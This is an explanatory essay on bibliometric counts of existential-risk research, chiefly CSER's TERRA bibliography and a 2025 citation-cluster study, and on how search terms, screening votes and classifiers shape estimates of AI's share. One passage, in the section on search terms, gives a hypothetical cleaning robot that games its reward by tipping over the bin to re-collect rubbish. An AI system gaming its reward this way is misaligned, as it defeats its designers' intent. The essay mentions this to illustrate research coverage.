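# What Gorm Shackelford's bibliometric work shows about how AI risk is studied

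## The living bibliography and how it finds research on AI risk

The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA) is an online bibliography of research on human extinction and global catastrophe. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, opened it to volunteers in October 2017. CSER's call for help, *Contribute to an existential risk bibliography* (2017), names Gorm Shackelford as project lead. TERRA covers ten kinds of risk, including artificial intelligence, climate change, war, natural pandemics and asteroid impacts. CSER researchers and their co-authors have since made further counts from other sources. This work is a form of bibliometrics, which measures a body of research through its publications, authors, outlets and citations. It gives a rough estimate of how much research on catastrophe concerns AI, but a count can include only what its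 search found, so the estimate depends heavily on how papers get onto the list.

Shackelford came to the subject from conservation science. His CSER staff profile, *Gorm Shackelford*, lists his background as biodiversity, conservation and ecosystem services. It describes his research as evidence synthesis, which means finding, assessing and combining the results of many separate studies. Synthesis helps people such as a park manager who wants to know whether some measure helps wildlife, but who cannot read five hundred papers and could be misled by any single one. After developing TERRA, he moved to Cambridge's Department of Zoology to synthesise evidence on managing invasive species. Shackelford and his co-authors also built Metadataset, open-source software that lets researchers publish reviews that they can keep up to date.

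Research relevant to human extinction comes from AI, biosecurity, climate science, ecology and philosophy, and there was more of it than anyone at CSER could read. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues introduced TERRA in a 2020 paper in *Futures*, *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*. They used the term "synthesis gap" for the difference between the research that exists and the part that has been systematically reviewed and used in decisions. A systematic review tries to find and assess all the evidence on a question by stated rules, to limit bias. One of its slowest steps is screening, in which people read titles and abstracts to decide which publications meet the inclusion criteria. TERRA speeds up only this step. People still have to read the publications and extract the evidence, which Shackelford and colleagues took to include philosophical arguments as well as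 data.

Reading lists on the subject already existed. Baum (2011) had compiled one by hand, *Bibliography*, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States later took over and extended. Shackelford and colleagues found that the existing lists lacked a transparent search strategy with clearly stated inclusion criteria. Without these, an outsider cannot tell why one paper is included and another is not. They wanted a living bibliography, updated through new searches at regular intervals, that other people could check.

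TERRA's definitions of risk limit which research it covers. It defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could kill roughly 10 million people or more, and an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Other authors define existential risk by the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so an unbreakable worldwide tyranny could count even if everyone survived it. Much of what newspapers call AI risk, such as biased hiring software or a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, falls well below TERRA's threshold.

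### From keywords to a bibliography

Shackelford and colleagues based their search on the Global Challenges Bibliography, an appendix to Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 2015 report *Global Challenges: 12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilization*. The appendix covered publications up to 2013 and gave the keywords used to find them. Shackelford and colleagues ran those keywords through Scopus, a commercial database made up mainly of journal articles, and compared the results with the appendix. If the search missed a publication that was in both Scopus and the appendix, they added a keyword that would catch it, unless every candidate keyword seemed too unspecific to existential risk. They used Scopus because it was the only database they could query automatically, which the monthly searches required.

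This procedure produced 29 phrases to search for in titles, abstracts and keywords. They include "existential risk", "human extinction", "global catastrophe" and "x-risk", as well as looser phrases such as "doom", "apocalypse", "end of the world" and "catastrophic collapse". For reference lists, the team kept only eight phrases, all of them more technical. The search picks up a publication if it has at least one match, either in its title, abstract or keywords or in its reference list.

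Loose search phrases return many irrelevant results. Haselwimmer (2020), in *Concept Mapping for CSER's "TERRA" Project*, mapped the abstracts from TERRA's search by the similarity of their wording and found articles about structural collapse near those about societal collapse. Someone therefore has to sort the results, and TERRA let anyone register as a volunteer to do this. The website showed each volunteer titles and abstracts in random order and asked whether each publication was relevant. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had screened 10,001 publications between them. One "relevant" vote was enough to include a publication in the downloadable bibliography.

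Volunteers applied inclusion criteria that required a publication to be explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of a global catastrophe. An estimate of the chance that an asteroid kills everyone qualified, but a study of the geological traces of a past impact did not. Climate research qualified only if it concerned catastrophic climate change on a global scale. The criteria also covered general discussions of existential risk, comparisons between risks (the example in the instructions was asteroids and AI), and philosophical work on topics such as the value of future lives. They excluded art, fiction and religion.

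Volunteers also tagged each relevant publication with the specific risks it discussed. On TERRA's methods page, CSER divides the causes of catastrophe into fifteen categories and uses ten of them as tags. The AI tag is for publications about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Papers on lethal autonomous weapons may also go under "war or terrorism". Permanent totalitarian rule is one of the five categories not used as tags, so a paper on how AI might entrench a dictatorship fits the scheme badly, although a volunteer could still tag it as AI.

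### What the search terms do to AI research

The search phrases include no AI terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "superintelligence", "machine learning" or "alignment" (the usual word for making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend). A paper on AI therefore reaches the volunteers only if its title, abstract, keywords or reference list contains terms about catastrophe.

Two invented papers show the effect. In the first, a philosopher asks whether people could keep control of a superintelligence, and argues that losing control might be irreversible and fatal to humanity. The abstract contains none of the 29 phrases, but the paper cites Nick Bostrom's 2013 article "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". "Existential risk" is one of the eight phrases searched for in reference lists, so Scopus returns the paper. A volunteer reads the abstract, marks it relevant and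 tags it as AI.

This is a weak basis for including a paper. If the philosopher had cited only Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which is far more directly on the subject, the bibliography would have missed the paper because the book's title doesn't match the search terms.

The second paper is a technical study of reward misspecification, which occurs when the score a system learns to maximise differs from what its designers want. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for each piece of rubbish it picks up might learn to tip the bin over and pick up the same rubbish again. The paper measures how often this happens in simulated tasks and tests a remedy. It mentions no catastrophe and cites only other machine-learning papers, so Scopus never returns it and no volunteer sees it. Even if a stray reference had brought it into the results, a volunteer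 who followed the criteria would probably have rejected it, because any connection with human extinction is implicit.

There is a decent case for leaving the second paper out. TERRA is a bibliography of work about catastrophe, and the same rule excludes most research on vaccines and crop failure, though that research might also save many lives in a disaster. Shackelford and colleagues limited their search to existential risk in general partly because the compilers of the Global Challenges Bibliography had called the literature on some single risks, such as climate change, "too voluminous to catalogue". CSER planned a separate search for each risk, with its own search terms.

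The rule can miss research on AI safety. Some people work on reward misspecification because they fear that a much more capable system with the wrong goal would be disastrous, but they may see no need to say so in an abstract. A count from TERRA therefore measures research that discusses catastrophe from AI, not all the research that might prevent one, and a small number in the AI category is not evidence that few people work on AI safety.

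CSER's *All publications*, the list on TERRA's website, includes a 2023 article by J. A. Gupta that clearly matches the search because its title contains "Existential Risk". The list also includes a 2024 article by R. C. Brooks, "How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?". Its title contains none of the search phrases, so the match must be in the abstract, keywords or references.

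### The classifier

Because new publications keep arriving, Shackelford and colleagues trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to do part of the sorting. The examples were abstracts that volunteers had already labelled. After discarding publications without abstracts, they randomly chose 80% of the rest for training and kept 20% for testing. The network turned each of the first 200 words of an abstract into a vector, a row of numbers that reflects the word's relationship to the other words in the abstract. A further layer combined these vectors, and the network then output a probability that the publication was relevant.

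A probability still has to become a yes or a no, and the choice of threshold involves a trade-off. Recall is the share of all relevant publications that the classifier finds. Precision is the share of the publications it flags that really are relevant. Suppose that 100 relevant papers exist and the classifier flags 200, of which 80 are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. A lower threshold flags more papers, which tends to raise recall and reduce precision. The team set three thresholds and let users choose. The August 2018 test gave these results, with the last two columns applying them to the 2,758 publications that nobody had yet screened:

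| Model | Recall | Precision | Flagged, out of 2,758 | Estimated relevant among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

The high-recall model flagged 1,258 publications, or 46% of the total, and at 24% precision about 305 of them should be relevant. A reviewer who trusts the model reads those 1,258 abstracts and skips the other 1,500 or so. This probably saves less time than the number of skipped abstracts suggests, because people can dismiss many irrelevant papers quickly, as Shackelford and colleagues pointed out. If the 305 relevant papers are 96% of all the relevant ones, there are about 318 in total and the reviewer misses about 13.

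The estimate of 13 is uncertain. The same division gives a total of about 309 relevant papers for the medium-recall model and only 244 for the low-recall one, though all three models screened the same publications. Shackelford and colleagues separately estimated the total at 303, slightly fewer than the 305 that the high-recall model had supposedly already found. They based this estimate on the publications that at least two volunteers had read, 11% of which at least two had marked relevant. Of all screened publications, 23% had at least one such vote, so requiring only one vote would have roughly doubled the estimate. The team warned that its precision and recall figures came from the test set and might not hold for unread papers.

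The low precision is visible on CSER's *All publications* page for the high-recall model, which includes studies of extinction risk in placental mammals, desertification on China's Loess Plateau and tsunamis from landslides at Santorini. The stricter low-recall list is better. It includes a clearly relevant paper on Antarctic sea ice after a nuclear war, but also an irrelevant comparison of green policy among small firms in Slovakia and Hungary.

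The 96% recall is an average over all risks, and the paper gives no separate figure for AI, so the classifier could miss a larger or smaller share of AI research. The figure also covers only publications that the keyword search had already returned. The classifier never receives the invented paper on reward misspecification, for example, so that paper is not counted in the 4% it misses. Nobody has measured TERRA's recall against all the research on AI catastrophe, but it must be lower than 96%, perhaps much lower.

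Shackelford and colleagues thought the tool worked well for recommending papers and might replace manual screening where missing some papers is acceptable. In a later guide, CSER said that volunteers had sometimes been too permissive and that staff had removed some irrelevant papers by hand. CSER also cited some evidence that large language models could improve both precision and recall, but thought it might be too soon to adopt them.

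### Updates and the missing AI bibliography

Each month TERRA repeats the Scopus search, and the classifier scores the new results. Participants then receive those likely to be relevant by email. According to CSER's *About* page, a publication enters the bibliography only once a person has agreed that it is relevant. CSER also published selections for a wider audience. Its *TERRA updates 2019-2021* lists seventeen, from July 2019 to January 2021, each with 2 to 21 publications.

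TERRA continued after those public digests ended. A note at the head of the 2024 reprint of Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues' *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning*, in Open Book Publishers' *An Anthology of Global Risk*, described the bibliography as still maintained and updated. In November 2025, CSER's home page for the project, *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, still advertised monthly updates "from June 2019 to today". The website's list at that time included David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis", a 2024 paper that questions whether AI could rapidly improve itself to superintelligence, so the searches had run at least into 2024. This evidence doesn't establish whether TERRA was still adding new publications in 2026.

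A bibliography for AI alone could have used its own search terms, which would have removed much of the difficulty with them. Shackelford and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020 as a fallback if a synthesis across all existential risks proved impossible. In November 2025, CSER still listed it on TERRA's website as "to be announced", along with one for asteroid impacts. Whether it has appeared since is unknown.

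## What the first 10,001 screened publications showed about AI

TERRA has no separate AI bibliography, so its best evidence about AI comes from the tags that volunteers put on publications in the general bibliography. Shackelford and colleagues analysed the tags as they stood on 31 August 2018, after about ten months of screening. By then, 51 volunteers had assessed 10,001 of the 12,635 publications in the database, and 2,313 of those assessed had been judged relevant by at least one person.

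Shackelford and colleagues did not state in their text how many of the 2,313 publications were about AI. They plotted the number for each type of risk as a bar in a chart, and a percentage estimated from the height of a bar would look more precise than it is. CSER offers the bibliography as a download, but volunteers have added publications and staff have removed some since 2018. The entries in CSER's online list have no risk tags, and counting by title would be unreliable too. Some entries are obviously about AI, such as "Evolution and control of artificial superintelligence". Another is only a correction to a survey of catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence, and someone counting carelessly would treat it as a separate piece of research.

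### One vote or two

The size of the bibliography depends on how many people must mark a publication as relevant. At least two people had read 5,961 of the 10,001 publications. Of these, 1,722 had been marked as relevant by at least one person, but only 628 by two or more.

Most of the 2,313 relevant publications had the support of only one reader. Nobody else had read 591 of them, and another 1,094 had at least two readers but only one who thought them relevant. That left 628, or 27%, with the support of at least two readers. Requiring a second vote would therefore cut the bibliography by almost three quarters, although some of the 591 would surely have gained a vote if someone else had read them.

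The permissiveness that staff later described in CSER's *Key concepts* was partly deliberate, because the team had asked volunteers to skip a publication if they were uncertain about it, or to err on the side of including it if they were torn.

To measure consistency, Shackelford and colleagues gave each publication with at least two readers an agreement score. The score was 100% if all the readers called the publication relevant or all called it irrelevant, and 50% if they split evenly. They described only these cases, so it is unclear whether a publication that one reader in three called relevant scored 33% or 67%.

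The volunteers agreed much more about which publications to exclude than about which to include. Average agreement was 56% across the 1,722 publications with at least one relevant vote, so roughly one person rejected a publication for each person who accepted it. Adding the 4,239 publications that all their readers rejected raises the average to 87%, but many of those were easy to reject.

AI was one of five types of risk for which agreement was significantly above the 56% average. The others were biotechnology (the highest, at 74%), climate change, biological disasters such as natural pandemics, and cosmic disasters such as asteroid impacts. Agreement did not differ significantly from the average for ecosystem failure, geological disaster, system failure, war or terrorism, and other science or technology. The agreement score for AI and the number of AI publications appear only as bars in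 a chart, without exact figures.

If AI papers get a second vote more often than most papers, requiring two votes would probably remove a smaller proportion of them and raise AI's share of what was left. Any estimate of that share therefore depends partly on how sure one wants to be that each paper is about catastrophe.

The statistical evidence has some weaknesses. A type of risk with few publications can differ from the average and still fail a significance test. Shackelford and colleagues reported no tests comparing one type of risk with another, so their results do not establish that people agreed more about AI than about, say, war. They also describe the comparison inconsistently, as a test against publications with no specific risk tag in the methods section but against the average for all publications in the results. Finally, a paper with several relevant votes has had more chances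 to be tagged, which could raise the agreement score of every tagged group.

### Why people agreed more about AI

Shackelford and colleagues suggested that some risks might be "more definitive of existential risk as a field", which would mean that people recognise a paper on AI as a typical example of the subject. This is plausible, because the AI tag is for papers on superintelligence, which often discuss what it might do to humanity as a whole. By contrast, CSER's tag for war or terrorism also covers chemical weapons, most uses of which would kill far fewer than 10 million people, so readers have to judge the scale of each case. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the geological tag is for super-volcanoes, about as narrow a subject as superintelligence, and agreement there was no better than average.

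The results poorly fit the team's other suggestion, that people might agree about AI because it is a bigger risk. Agreement was above average for cosmic disasters but not for war, and few people would rank gamma-ray bursts above nuclear war. The volunteers were also judging what papers were about, not how big the risks were, and a paper can clearly be about a gamma-ray burst that kills everyone, however unlikely that event is.

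The pattern may also reflect who volunteered. CSER recruited people through its website, Facebook, Twitter and a workshop at a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk. Nineteen people assessed at least 500 publications each, and eight of them worked at CSER. Such people have probably read a good deal about superintelligence and can quickly recognize a paper on it. Volcanologists might agree less about AI and more about volcanoes. Shackelford and colleagues acknowledged that their volunteers were not a random sample, but they did not compare volunteers by background, so the size of this effect is unknown. Giving the same abstracts to researchers from several fields would help test it.

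AI papers were probably just easier for these particular volunteers to recognise. That is no evidence about how dangerous AI is.

The team warned that if some risks do seem more typical of the field, researchers should "beware of marginalizing" the others. The team's own ranking could have this effect, because it ordered the bibliography by relevant votes minus irrelevant votes. A paper on ecosystem failure that divides its readers scores near zero and ranks below papers that everyone accepts. Someone who reads only the top of the list may therefore see too much on AI and biotechnology and too little on ecosystems. Shackelford and colleagues described the ranking as only a starting point and thought that a systematic reviewer would need to consider every publication with at least one relevant vote.

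### Growth, and a fall after 2010

Shackelford and colleagues also plotted the number of publications for each year from 1978 to 2017. These trends cover all the risks together, so they do not measure the growth of research on AI. The team wrote that the number of publications found by the search was increasing "at an exponential rate". Exponential growth means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period of the same length. The curves that they fitted, however, are quadratic, which means that they depend on the square of the year, and in percentage terms such growth eventually slows down. With *x* as the year and *y* as the number of publications, the equations are:

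- All publications found: *y* = 0.393332*x*² − 1555.64*x* + 1,538,163
- Relevant publications: *y* = 0.04247*x*² − 166.197714*x* + 162,574

Putting in the years 2000 and 2017 gives these values, which are points on the curves and not actual counts:

| Year | Publications found | Relevant publications | Relevant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 211 | 59 | 28% |
| 2017 | 625 | 133 | 21% |

The number of publications found per year roughly triples in 17 years. If growth were exponential, it would triple again by 2034, to about 1,850 a year, but the fitted quadratic reaches only about 1,270. Shackelford and colleagues gave no exponential fit, so the safest reading of "exponential" is as a loose word for fast growth.

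The team was surprised and concerned that the share of relevant publications was falling. On the fitted curves, a volunteer had to read 3.6 publications to find a relevant one among those published in 2000, but 4.7 among those published in 2017.

The size of this fall is uncertain because the coefficient 0.04247 is rounded to five decimal places. It is multiplied by the square of the year, about 4 million, so the rounding can shift the relevant counts for both years by about 20 in the same direction. If both counts were 20 lower, the relevant share would be about 18% in each year and there would be no fall.

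The total number of relevant publications makes that unlikely. A curve fitted by ordinary least squares, the usual method, adds up to the same total as the data. The published curve adds up to about 2,210 relevant publications over the 40 years, close to the 2,313 that volunteers had marked in all. If the curve were 20 lower in every year, about 900 relevant publications would have to date from 2018 or from before 1978, which is hard to believe. So the share probably did fall, by roughly the amount in the table.

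The number of publications also seemed to rise rapidly after 2000 and then fall rapidly after 2010, which surprised the team. They offered no explanation. Both fitted curves keep rising through the 2010s, so they describe this period badly, and the true number for 2017 may be well below 625. A fall is also hard to reconcile with the claim of exponential growth. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes considerable growth over the past two decades, so any fall doesn't seem to have lasted. Research on AI could have grown throughout, even while the total for all risks was falling.

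### A map of the abstracts

Haselwimmer published a concept map of the same bibliography in April 2020. The map is based on the wording of the abstracts CSER held in March 2020, so it includes publications that were added after the 2018 analysis.

The method begins by counting phrases. Each phrase has its own axis, and an abstract's position on that axis is the number of times it uses the phrase. Suppose the only two phrases were "superintelligence" and "asteroid". An abstract that mentions superintelligence three times would sit at (3, 0), one that mentions it twice at (2, 0), and one that mentions asteroids four times at (0, 4). The two AI abstracts are 1 unit apart, and the asteroid abstract is more than 4 units from either of them.

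Real abstracts contain too many phrases to draw an axis for each. Haselwimmer flattened the points into two dimensions with an algorithm called UMAP, which tends to keep similar abstracts close together, and coloured the clusters with another algorithm. To label the areas, he added Wikipedia articles such as "AI takeover" and "Technological singularity" to the data, so that each would land near abstracts with similar wording.

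Haselwimmer first mapped every publication that at least one reviewer had marked relevant. He noticed that single reviewers had made some mistakes, so he made a second map of only the publications that more than one reviewer had accepted. On this map, AI formed a fairly distinct cluster, as did climate change, insurance, World War III and some other topics. AI probably stood out because papers on superintelligence share a vocabulary that is rare in papers on asteroids or floods, and because the two-vote rule removed many doubtful papers that would have made the clusters less distinct. The AI cluster is consistent with the high agreement on AI in 2018, but it doesn't independently confirm it, because the volunteers' votes decided which abstracts went on the map.

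The clusters can also mislead. UMAP sometimes groups points that have little in common, and short abstracts may not contain enough words to place them accurately. Very few of the papers near the label "Pandemic" were about infectious disease, and most seemed to be about disasters in cities. Adding the Wikipedia articles used as labels also changed where the abstracts landed. Haselwimmer thought the clearest clusters might just be the topics with the most articles, and called for more research to check whether they were genuine. He didn't say how many papers were in the AI cluster, so the map doesn't supply the missing AI count.

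The map was more useful for finding irrelevant papers. Haselwimmer selected an area in one corner that contained 1,050 articles, mostly on cell biology, cancer and other medical research. None had two votes for relevance. Many had entered the database through the search phrase "survival of human", which might be followed by "civilisation" in a paper on catastrophe but is more likely to be followed by "cells" or "organs" in medical research.

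Haselwimmer tried a filter that caught any article containing "survival of human" together with "cells", "cancer", "in vitro" or "apoptosis" (a form of cell death). It caught 494 articles, none of which reviewers had accepted as relevant. Removing them eliminated the large medical cluster but revealed smaller clusters of irrelevant papers. Other search phrases also bring in irrelevant papers. For example, "global collapse" brought in a 2019 astrophysics paper on dense clumps of gas, which is still in CSER's online list.

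None of these medical papers is about AI. Dividing the number of AI papers by the number of search results would therefore count cancer research in the total and make AI look rarer than it is in research on catastrophe. The medical papers might also help explain why the relevant share fell between 2000 and 2017. If medical publishing grew faster than research on catastrophe, medical papers would make up a larger share of each year's results. This is only a guess, because Haselwimmer did not break the medical papers down by year.

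He also proposed using the clusters to design a separate search for each topic. For AI, CSER could take typical phrases from the papers reviewers had accepted and search Scopus for them. This should find papers on superintelligence that use none of TERRA's 29 phrases about catastrophe. It might still miss technical work on problems such as reward misspecification, because the new phrases would come from papers the old search had found.

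## AI's share, growth and outlets in the 2025 reviews

In July 2025, five years after the TERRA paper, Jehn and colleagues used a different database to estimate that around a quarter of each year's publications on existential and global catastrophic risk focus on AI. Florian Ulrich Jehn works at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. Three of the other eight authors, Constantin Arnscheidt, Lalitha Sundaram and Luke Kemp, work at CSER. Sundaram and Kemp also co-wrote the TERRA paper, but Shackelford was not an author of the new one.

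### Sorting papers by what they cite

On 3 July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications, for the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". The search covered titles, abstracts, and the full text where OpenAlex had it. It returned 3,437 documents.

Many of these were irrelevant, because people also write about the "existential risk" to an industry or a seriously ill patient. TERRA's volunteers had dealt with this by reading abstracts one at a time. Jehn and colleagues began with bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite many of the same references.

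In an invented example, paper A is about companies racing to build advanced AI, paper B is about a treaty to slow the race, and paper C is about growing food after a huge volcanic eruption. All three cite Bostrom's 2002 article that introduced the term "existential risk", as do 97 other documents in the collection. A and B also cite a specialised paper on arms races that only two other documents cite. On a simple count, A and B share two references, and C shares one with each of them.

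Jehn and colleagues gave less weight to frequently cited references by dividing the value of each shared reference by the number of times the whole collection cites it. The link between A and B is then 1/100 + 1/4 = 0.26, and C's link to either of them is 1/100 = 0.01. That makes the first link 26 times as strong as the second, instead of twice as strong. The program VOSviewer then grouped strongly linked documents into clusters, and the researchers read titles and abstracts to decide what each cluster was about.

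Jehn and colleagues dropped roughly half of the 3,437 documents because they had no connection to the main group. They also dropped documents that shared only one reference with the rest, and clusters of five documents or fewer. They then removed eight clusters that most of the authors thought irrelevant and three small ones with very few relevant papers, which left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. One cluster is on AI, another contains the field's founding texts, and the rest cover topics such as climate change, pandemics, governance and food security.

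The filtering removed some important work on AI. Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk is not in the AI cluster, nor is Ben Goertzel's 2015 critique of Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments about AI. It excluded some documents only because OpenAlex had a wrong or missing reference list for them. Jehn and colleagues looked through the unconnected documents by hand and discussed the relevant ones, but did not add them to the clusters.

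One of the two anonymous referees of Jehn and colleagues' paper noted that the method depends heavily on subjective judgements, so anyone repeating it would probably get somewhat different results. But the referee considered the methods solid and asked for no changes to them. Jehn and colleagues published their data and code, so other researchers can at least check the automated steps.

### A quarter of the papers

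Jehn and colleagues found more papers on AI than on any other specific risk, with climate change a close second. They give no exact number for AI, but a quarter of 1,105 is about 275.

The search phrases probably favour AI. Academic work on AI catastrophe developed alongside the term "existential risk" in the 2000s, whereas scientists had already studied nuclear war for decades without it. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, and Jehn and colleagues found that most research on it has no bibliographic connection to this literature. If they had counted every paper on nuclear winter, AI's share would have been smaller. They also cite a 2020 study by Boyd and Wilson with a very different result, in which nuclear war accounted for 69% of the mentions of existential hazards in the UN's digital library.

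But the same search phrases, like TERRA's, also miss technical research on AI safety. A broader search would add papers to both the AI count and the total, and these data don't show whether AI's share would rise or fall. A quarter is a reasonable estimate of AI's share of research that uses the field's own terms, but a poor estimate of its share of all research relevant to human extinction.

Papers in the AI cluster share many references with the founding texts, and only the climate cluster has a comparable overlap. Jehn and colleagues thought the overlap with AI was likely due to early scholars' particular interest in the subject. This may be true, but it doesn't explain the overlap with climate change. Cluster size is another possible reason. The measure adds up the links between papers in two clusters, so large clusters can score highly even if most pairs of papers have little in common.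 An average per pair would be a better test.

The second referee for Jehn and colleagues objected to the draft's related claim that the field focuses on AI because of its origins. The referee called this "potentially misleading" because Bostrom's 2002 article had only one paragraph on AI and the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* had only one chapter on it. The referee thought the focus on AI came later, after people had studied the topic more, and was very unlikely to change.

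Jehn and colleagues rewrote the passage. In the published version, they trace the field to fears of nuclear war and acknowledge that the 2002 article mentioned AI only in passing. They still attribute the focus on AI partly to the field's early work, and add that this attention "has intensified over time".

Jehn and colleagues' own data give little support for that last claim, at least since 2010. They reported that the clusters' shares had stayed fairly similar since then. The main changes they listed were a decline in governance papers, a jump in pandemic papers in 2020 and the start of the food security cluster in 2015. AI's share may have risen before 2010, but there were so few papers then that one or two more could have changed the percentages a lot.

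### What the AI papers are about

Most papers in the AI cluster concern existential risk, and most of those focus on human extinction. For example, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which teams can develop AI faster by taking less care over safety. Turchin and Denkenberger classified possible catastrophes by the AI's stage of development, from narrow systems that cannot improve themselves to mature ones with abilities far beyond those of humans. Sotala and Gloor wrote about futures in which most people survive but suffer terribly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that existing AI could make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by increasing political tension between countries.

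Other papers in the cluster argue that people overstate the danger. Müller and Cannon's paper, for example, criticises the case for existential risk from AI, and Jehn and colleagues list it among those that argue for focusing instead on risks such as biotechnology or nuclear weapons. It counts towards the AI total the same as a paper that predicts human extinction, so growth in the cluster doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are more alarmed.

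A substantial minority of the papers are not about catastrophe. Some cover near-term problems, such as the use of AI in bureaucratic decisions, and others cover the ethics of digital minds. Harris and Anthis reviewed the literature on digital minds and concluded that most scholars think artificial entities could in principle deserve moral consideration. Bryson and colleagues argued against giving such entities legal personhood, because they could not be held accountable the way humans can.

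Many of these papers would fail TERRA's inclusion criteria, so the share specifically about AI catastrophe could be well below a quarter. But some AI papers are in other clusters. In the cluster on reasoning and risk, most papers about a specific danger deal with AI or other technologies. Jehn and colleagues did not publish a count for each theme, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

They recommended that researchers call the field "global catastrophic risk", because the phrase has fewer unrelated uses than "existential risk". This is sensible advice for future authors, but a reviewer who searched only for that phrase today would miss a lot of research on AI, because most papers in the AI cluster use "existential risk".

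### Journals and authors

No journal covers the whole field. *Futures*, which published the TERRA paper, and *AI & Society* appear most often. Jehn and colleagues wrote that *Futures* appears only in the founding-texts cluster, and *AI & Society* only in the clusters on AI and on reasoning and risk.

That cannot be literally true, because the reasoning and risk cluster includes a 2018 paper in *Futures* by Aicardi and colleagues, which touches on how science fiction shapes fears of AI. Jehn and colleagues were probably describing only the most common journals in each cluster. A search for research on AI risk should start with *AI & Society* but include other journals too.

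Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed about 60% of the publications, and few authors were from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The search phrases were in English, which probably exaggerates this concentration.

About 75% of authors were men, according to software that estimates gender from first names. The software can misclassify individuals and has no category for non-binary people, but the imbalance is too large for occasional errors to explain. None of the ten most prolific authors was a woman. The AI cluster was also heavily male, while the pandemic and biotechnology clusters were closest to an even split.

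Small groups of authors wrote most of the papers in the founding-texts and food security clusters, but not most of the AI papers. AI's quarter share is therefore not simply the work of a few prolific people.

The second referee was more interested in which writings had been influential than in who had published most, so Jehn and colleagues added a comparison based on citations and OpenAlex's relevance score. The leading general works on the field were Bostrom's 2002 article, the 2008 book and Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about AI, had more citations than any of them.

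### Why the totals differ

Sundaram and Mani (2025) published a much smaller count in May 2025, in a review titled *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. Sundaram and Lara Mani, who both work at CSER, wrote the review as an introduction to the subject for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. They called their count "crude".

Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents in Scopus for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". Web of Science, another commercial database, returned 244 and 76. Some documents may use both phrases, so the Scopus searches found between 455 and 586 different documents. They did not count AI papers separately.

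| Study | Source and end date | Search | Documents found | Left after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford and colleagues | Scopus, August 2018 | 29 phrases, 8 of them also in reference lists | 12,635 | 2,313 |
| Jehn and colleagues | OpenAlex, July 2024 | 2 phrases, including in full text | 3,437 | 1,105 |
| Sundaram and Mani | Scopus, 2024 | "existential risk" | 455 | No screening reported |
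| Sundaram and Mani | Scopus, 2024 | "global catastrophic risk" | 131 | No screening reported |

Jehn and colleagues' 3,437 search results should be compared with TERRA's 12,635, not with its 2,313, which is the number left after people had screened most of the results. The 2,313 should be compared with Jehn and colleagues' 1,105.

TERRA's search found far more papers than Jehn and colleagues' did, even though it ended six years earlier, because it used many more phrases. For example, TERRA's search could find a paper on nuclear winter that mentions "human survival" but neither of Jehn and colleagues' phrases, while theirs could not. TERRA's one-vote rule also raised its total after screening. If TERRA had required two votes, that total would have been below Jehn and colleagues' 1,105.

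Full-text search probably explains much of the gap between OpenAlex's 3,437 results and Scopus's 455. OpenAlex searches a paper's full text when it has it, but Scopus doesn't search the body of a paper. A paper on AI in hospitals that mentions "existential risk" only once, on its twelfth page, could therefore appear in OpenAlex's results but not in Scopus's. OpenAlex may also cover some publications that Scopus leaves out.

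Most of the documents that Sundaram and Mani found in Scopus were in the social sciences, as one would expect if such searches miss much of the technical work. The US and UK accounted for 64.8% of publications, which is close to Jehn and colleagues' result, and other European countries accounted for 38.8%. These shares total more than 100%, presumably because papers with authors in several countries count more than once.

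The three studies are not fully independent, since Sundaram is an author of all of them. Their totals differ mainly because of the choice of phrases, database and screening rule, so anyone who quotes a total should state those choices.

### Growth since 2010

Jehn and colleagues found about 10 documents from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023, an average increase of about 23% a year. Sundaram and Mani also reported a sharp increase from around 2010.

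These figures cover all risks together. If AI's share was about a quarter throughout, the number of AI papers rose from two or three in 2010 to about 40 in 2023. The 2010 estimate is very uncertain, but the total grew so fast that the number of AI papers must have increased a great deal if AI's share stayed anywhere near a quarter.

The number of documents fell in 2020, when every cluster except pandemics shrank or stood still. Jehn and colleagues suggested that researchers had turned to COVID-19, so the pause in AI papers that year probably doesn't reflect a loss of interest. Their search ended in July 2024, so 2023 is the last full year in the count, and AI's one-quarter share may no longer hold for papers published since.

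The trend is harder to reconcile with TERRA. Jehn and colleagues wrote that TERRA's manually tagged papers showed the same overall growth, but Shackelford and colleagues had reported a rapid fall in publications after 2010.

Incomplete screening probably doesn't explain the fall. About a fifth of TERRA's search results were still unread, but Shackelford and colleagues pointed out that the results were read in random order, so the trend should still be about right. Delays in adding new papers to Scopus might explain a low figure for 2017, but not a decline that began around 2010.

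The two studies may have described different data. Jehn and colleagues did not say which version of TERRA they used, and a later version would include the years after 2017, when much of the growth in their count probably took place. Shackelford and colleagues did not say whether the fall was in all search results or only in the relevant ones. If irrelevant papers caused the fall, the number of relevant papers could have kept increasing.

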